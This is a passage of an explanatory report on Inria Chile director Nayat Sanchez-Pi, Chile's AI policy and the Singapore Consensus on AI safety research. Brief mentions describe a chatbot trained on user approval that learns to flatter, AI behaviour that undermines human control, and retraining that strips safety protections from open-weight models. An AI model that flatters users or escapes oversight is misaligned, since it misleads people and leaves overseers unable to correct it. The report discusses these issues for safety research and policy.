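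These aims are reasonable, but they leave open who decides what the public interest is and what happens when two of the aims conflict. The same problem arises with the other new Associate Team, MULTIMEDIAT, which is developing conversational agents to mediate political debates. The agents would analyse people's arguments, speech and facial expressions and guide them towards consensus. This might help opponents understand each other, but it might also push a minority to give up a position it has good reason to hold, which comes close to the manipulation Kleiner warned about. Publishing the code would let experts inspect the agents, but someone would still have to decide when consensus is desirable.

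### The AI bill and the change of government

Sanchez-Pi and her co-authors had criticised Chile's draft AI policy in the Roadmap, and in 2024 the ministry made support for public policy one of her Center's six projects. The announcement does not specify which policies the project would support or how, so it is not evidence that she advised on any particular policy.

The most important candidate was the AI bill that Boric's government sent to Congress in May 2024 as boletín 16.821-19. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban uses with unacceptable risks, such as manipulating people without their knowledge, and require measures such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk uses. For lower-risk systems such as chatbots, companies would mainly have to disclose that the system is AI. Companies would classify their own systems, without needing approval in advance.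 They would need good tests to report honestly that a system is reliable, and the Center's evaluation project could have helped with that.

The bill's future is now uncertain. José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. In August, Arriaza (2026) reported in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* that the science ministry was preparing a new AI bill. The new minister, Ximena Lincolao, said Chile had to create with AI as well as consume it.

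The Center kept working after the change of government. In May 2026 Sanchez-Pi reported on its progress to a delegation from the French foreign ministry, and in June the University of Chile advertised the Center's next internships. By then the Center's listed research themes included "Safe AI" and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) but no longer policy support, possibly only because the list was written for student researchers. These activities are evidence that Inria, French officials and a Chilean university support the Center, but it is unclear how far Chile's new ministers do.

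In November 2026 Lincolao signed an agreement with the US company OpenAI on AI for the Chilean state, which involves no commitment to buy anything, according to BioBioChile's *OpenAI explica acuerdo con Chile firmado por Lincolao* (2026). Two days later BioBioChile published an opinion column, *El espejismo de Silicon Valley* (2026), whose title calls Silicon Valley a mirage and accuses the state of turning its back on its own intelligence.

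### Partnership or dependence?

Sanchez-Pi's work with European institutions in the region began before the Center. On 22 March 2023 she spoke in Buenos Aires at a seminar organised by Argentina's foreign ministry and Team Europe, a group made up of the EU delegation and member states' embassies. Mediabanco lists her as an expert in the workshop on AI ethics, alongside Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, and Beatriz Busaniche of Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital-rights group. They discussed transparent and fair uses of AI and their effects on human rights and security. Inria Chile had also taken part in UNESCO's first global forum on AI ethics in December 2022, though that alone does not show that she was personally involved.

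The EU presents such cooperation as a way for both regions to become more independent. EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service, promises "links rather than dependencies" and praises Latam-GPT, the regional language model started by Chile's science ministry and National Centre for Artificial Intelligence. It also describes a planned supercomputing network between the two regions with an initial budget of 3 million euros, less than half of what the Chilean state is giving to one of its two new centres. The network could help researchers use existing machines, but its budget will not buy many new ones.

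Chile still has good reasons to work with Europe. It has very few of the region's GPUs, as Nogales reported, and it cannot build every part of an AI industry alone. A European partner also gives it an alternative to American companies. Inria's commitment to open-source software helps because Chileans can keep using and changing open code even if the partnership ends, whereas a company can withdraw access to a closed model or raise its price.

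The worry is that Chile would exchange one dependence for another. If Inria left, Chile would keep the open code, the supercomputers it paid for and the skills of students who came home. But it would lose the French stipends, any access to French computers and probably the Center itself, since an Inria branch runs it. Inria also makes the final decision on internships. Its staff interview the university's candidates and assign them to French centres, and a French defence and security officer must approve each one.

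Inria's newer partnership with Germany looks more equal. *Milestone for Europe's digital sovereignty* (2026), from DFKI, Germany's main AI research centre, describes a joint centre with offices at both institutes. If a Chilean institution had a similar share in running the Binational Center, Chile would have more influence over the Center's priorities and a better chance of continuing the work alone.

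Sanchez-Pi has a professional interest in this question because she directs Inria Chile and is a senior researcher at Inria in France. Inria Chile (2026) reported that she told the French delegation in May 2026 that the Center was "a concrete instrument of French scientific diplomacy" and fully aligned with France's priorities. A year earlier, she had praised Chile's supercomputers as a step towards Chilean sovereignty. Supporting French diplomacy and Chilean sovereignty is compatible as long as the two countries want the same things. If they disagree, for instance over whose researchers get scarce computing time, she would answer to a French institute while running a Center meant to serve both countries.

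## What part has she played in global work on AI safety?

Sanchez-Pi has played a small part in global AI safety research, and most of what she has said internationally in her own name is about who gets to take part in AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists her among its authors but credits no passage to her. She has also advised an international commission on military AI and spoken at a United Nations conference about unequal access to AI research.

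### How the Singapore Consensus came about

A planning committee that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell sent a draft to everyone attending the April 2025 conference. The draft drew on earlier lists of research priorities and on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The participants met on 26 April, and the writers revised the text through several rounds of written and spoken comments. The writers aimed to record broad agreement, so a contributor need not agree with every sentence.

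The document covers technical research, not policy. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Sanchez-Pi's plankton classifiers and frost forecasts are therefore outside its main scope, although some of the same testing methods apply to them.

The priorities fall into three areas. One is risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. One of its methods is the uplift study, which compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. For example, if 10 of 100 volunteers break into a practice computer network without AI and 30 of another 100 do so with it, the system has tripled the success rate. A developer that set a limit in advance can then tell whether the system exceeds it. A low result is less informative, because the volunteers may not have found the best way to use the system.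 Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that current tests cannot rule out a given dangerous ability.

Development means stating what a system should do, building it and checking that the system does it. The first step is hard. For example, developers who reward a chatbot for answers people like may end up with one that flatters users. Control covers ways to monitor systems after release and intervene when they misbehave.

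### What she contributed

SCAI (2025) lists 111 conference participants. The author list, which includes Sanchez-Pi, has 86 names, not counting two repeats, and omits some attendees, such as Miro Plueckebaum of the Singapore AI Safety Hub. So she probably did more than attend, but she may have commented in detail on the draft or simply agreed to add her name. Contributors spoke for themselves, so her name does not commit Inria or Chile to the text.

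Her institution appears to be the only one on the list in Latin America, and it is a branch of a French one. The list also includes Agnès Delaborde of France's INESIA, the evaluation institute that the Binational Center planned to work with. Inria is one of the four public bodies that make up INESIA, according to Inria Chile (2025). Sanchez-Pi could draw on years of work in Brazil and Chile, but one individual contributor gives little representation to a whole region.

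The 2026 edition came out of a second conference, in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributor list includes Fabien Le Voyer for Inria but not Sanchez-Pi, and it appears to include no Latin American institution. The contributors acknowledge that they wrote in English, that they came from only some regions, and that their conversation excludes much of the world's population.

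A region can also influence safety research by producing tests. Singapore organised a challenge in which experts from countries including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam tested advanced models for failures involving regional languages and values. The closest Latin American equivalent in Sanchez-Pi's work is the LLACA project, though it tests cultural knowledge rather than whether models resist misuse.

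### How the Consensus compares with the Roadmap

The Consensus and the 2021 Roadmap both address verification and how systems behave in use. They differ most on data, hardware and severe risks.

| Subject | Roadmap (2021) | Singapore Consensus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Formal proofs and explainable models | Formal proofs, study of models' inner workings, deliberate attacks |
| Behaviour in use | Models that pass tests but then differ | Unfamiliar conditions, misuse, interactions between AI agents |
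| Data | Too few good local examples | Too much web data to check properly |
| Hardware | Too expensive for many institutions | A place to monitor who is running what |
| Inequality | A major danger, with few remedies | One of several social effects to measure |
| Severe risks | Not on the research agenda | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |

The agreement on verification is limited. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet use formal verification to make strong guarantees about how the most advanced models behave.

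The two documents also cover different ways training can go wrong. The team building an underspecified frost forecast has the right goal but too little evidence to tell a good model from a bad one, so records from another valley would help. The flattering chatbot's developers have plenty of evidence but reward the wrong thing, and more ratings from the same users might make the problem worse.

The difference between the two groups' circumstances is clearest in hardware. The Roadmap aimed to help Latin American universities get chips they could not afford. Safety researchers see the same chips as a way to find out who is training powerful models, and perhaps to stop them. These aims are compatible, because a government could subsidise computing for local researchers and still monitor very large training runs. But a policy designed with only one aim in mind could easily harm the other, for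 instance by making small universities go through the same checks as a large developer.

The Consensus deals with loss of control, meaning AI that operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues thought existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this, but reported wide disagreement about the next several years. The 2026 edition of their report describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. The Roadmap was written before general-purpose chatbots were common, which probably explains part of the difference between it and the Consensus. The Consensus also leaves policy aside, so it could hardly address who should pay for computers in Latin America.

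### Does societal resilience narrow the gap?

The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased despite efforts to prevent them. This area covers repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, reporting incidents and teaching people to recognise AI-generated scams. These measures depend on skilled people, working institutions and money, which brings the Consensus closer to the Roadmap's concerns.

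Software repairs show the connection. Suppose attackers need a days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and an organisation needs p days to install the fix. Its exposure in days is

max(0, p − a).

If attackers take 10 days (a = 10), a bank that installs the fix in 7 days is never exposed, while a clinic that takes 40 days is exposed for 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the bank loses its safety margin and is exposed for 5 days, but the clinic is still in far more danger, with 38 days of exposure. Cutting the clinic's repair time to 5 days would reduce its exposure to 3 days.

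This matters because, according to the 2026 contributors, new models have increased the discovery of flaws in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They recommend AI tools that favour defenders and speed up repairs. These tools could help most where specialists are scarce, as they are in much of Latin America, but only if clinics and town halls there can get and use them. The shortage of practitioners that the Roadmap treated as slowing development is therefore also a safety problem.

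The new area does less to address inequality. The contributors themselves say that better technical tools do little to distribute AI's benefits fairly or to check power. Latin Americans could be better protected from other people's AI and still have little influence over how companies build it.

### Advice on military AI

At the Paris Peace Forum, an annual diplomatic meeting, in October 2025, Sanchez-Pi argued that the most urgent security challenge was no longer only physical force but "cognitive warfare". Inria Chile's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) describes this as attempts to manipulate people's decisions by spreading distrust and destabilising institutions. She thought AI could help defend against such attacks, for example by detecting unusual network activity, but could also help attackers exploit people's biases and personal data. Safety researchers share part of this concern,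 and the Consensus includes psychological manipulation among the dangerous capabilities to test for. However, Inria Chile's account gives no evidence that cognitive warfare is more urgent than other threats.

Since March 2024 she has belonged to the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), a Dutch government initiative. Inria Chile mistakenly places her "among the Commissioners". GC REAIM's report *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists a chair and 17 commissioners, and she is not one of them. According to GC REAIM, the report gives the judgement of the chair and commissioners, who drew on the advisers' ideas. Her influence on it is therefore as hard to trace as her influence on the Consensus.

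She wrote *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, a paper in the commission's series, with Edson Prestes and Maria Vanina Martinez. HCSS, the Hague research centre that serves as the commission's secretariat, lists it in *GC REAIM Publications*. At the Forum, she likewise said that research institutes should help shape the definitions and standards for AI, in line with international law and human agency. Definitions matter because two governments can both promise "human control" while one means a person who approves each strike and the other means a person who can cancel an attack already under way.

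The commission's firmest recommendation is a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of any decision to authorise nuclear weapons. The commission also asks states to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep people responsible, with proper training and testing. It proposes a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts. None of these recommendations specifically addresses cognitive warfare against civilians, which Sanchez-Pi considered the most urgent threat.

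Governments have so far responded cautiously. In the outcome text of the February 2026 summit on military AI, available from the Spanish Foreign Ministry, participants "take note" of the report, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without endorsing it.

### Would open science close the gap?

Sanchez-Pi argued for open science at the United Nations open science conference in Tokyo in October 2025. She credited much of AI's progress to researchers who shared their papers, data and code. She said a paper without its code is merely a recipe that nobody can properly reproduce. Inria Chile quotes her as calling open science a "necessary condition" for keeping up AI's momentum. She added that it was not enough, because the gap in computing power and skills was widening.

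Sanchez-Pi was right that openness is not enough, since free code is of little use without the hardware to run it. The need for openness depends on the purpose. A shop in Valparaíso can benefit from AI through a cheap subscription to a closed model. Researchers need openness much more if they want to inspect a model, retrain it for an indigenous language or keep using it after a company withdraws it. Openness also matters a great deal for her own goal, which was for people to participate actively in science and not just be "spectators or consumers" of what large companies do.

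She went too far when she said that closed science leads to a lack of innovation. Secrecy may well slow down everyone outside a company, but the companies that publish least have kept innovating. The 2026 contributors estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

### The problem with open weights

Open weights also create safety risks. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the filters and retrain the model, and nobody can recall the copies. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo the built-in protections. The 2026 contributors expected that some developers would soon release open models whose scientific abilities could raise serious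 risks of biological misuse.

Sanchez-Pi acknowledged in Tokyo that openness brings risks. She called for agreed "red lines" against autonomous cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. She also wanted developers to document their models' shortcomings and possible misuses. As an example of unintended harm, she described a biodiversity study whose published locations lead poachers to the animals. Her plankton team took a precaution against a similar risk by releasing only location data that was already public.

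The precaution is harder to apply to powerful models. A research team can delete the coordinates from a dataset and leave the rest useful, but dangerous knowledge isn't stored separately in a model's weights. The nearest equivalent is to remove dangerous material before training. In a 2025 study cited in the new edition of the Consensus, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that knowledge than standard protections added afterwards did. Nobody knows yet how many other abilities this would work for. Documentation would help an inexperienced but honest user, but it would not stop a malicious one and might even suggest ways to misuse the model.

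Most of what Sanchez-Pi recommends avoids this problem. Scikit-learn and a small frost-forecasting model give an attacker very little. The conflict concerns the most capable open-weight models, which could also do the most to make Latin American researchers independent of foreign companies. If developers withhold these models, the region loses access it cannot easily replace, but a dangerous release may hurt countries with slow software repairs and few specialists more than the country that built the model. A sensible compromise would be to release models openly by default but test the most capable ones first, including after deliberately retraining them to cause harm. Her red lines would need something like this to have any effect on models that anyone can download.

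### Other voices from the region

Loreto Bravo, who directs the Data Science Institute at Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo, puts more weight on controlling releases. She sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives Chile a voice in global assessments of AI risk. In El Mostrador's *Experta ONU, Loreto Bravo y riesgos de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), she said the main risks came from malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposed more research on defences and control over the release of new models. Sanchez-Pi also sees AI as a defence, so they disagree more about how much openness to accept than about the danger. Bravo shares Sanchez-Pi's concern about capacity. In *Loreto Bravo, la experta en IA que expondrá ante la ONU*, Corvalán (2026) reported that Bravo had warned in July that Chile had important gaps to close before it could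 benefit fully from AI.

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers economic effects, human rights and culture as well as security, so it leaves more room for Latin American concerns than the Singapore Consensus. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio, the panel's co-chair, warned that science cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or through malicious users. The panel also said that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a risk is clear.

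Civil-society groups and universities from the region set different priorities in Globethics' position paper *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026). Thirty organisations from ten countries contributed, along with regional and international groups, and the paper's supporters include Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence. The groups put harms that already affect people first, but they also address the risks of the most advanced models. Like Sanchez-Pi, they think open models help only alongside investment in computers and skills. They also ask for binding international rules.

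The groups' list of red lines is longer and stricter than hers. Both lists include mass surveillance, but the groups also want to ban lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring and predictive policing based on profiling, with no exceptions for any purpose or user. The main recommendations of GC REAIM, the commission Sanchez-Pi advised, don't include a general ban on autonomous weapons. Some of the groups would probably think the commission was too willing to regulate systems that they believe shouldn't be built at all.

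Globethics and its partners also have a more concrete plan for representation, which would use public money to keep Latin American experts in the bodies that write technical standards, where the region has few representatives and most documents are in English. They also want regional laboratories that test AI systems using data broken down by language and gender, accept one another's results and cooperate with the international network of AI safety institutes. Such testing would give the region more lasting influence than a place at a conference, because its researchers would bring evidence that others lack, such as whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Quechua. The Binational Center's planned work with INESIA on evaluation could contribute to such a regional network if its tests went beyond cultural knowledge.
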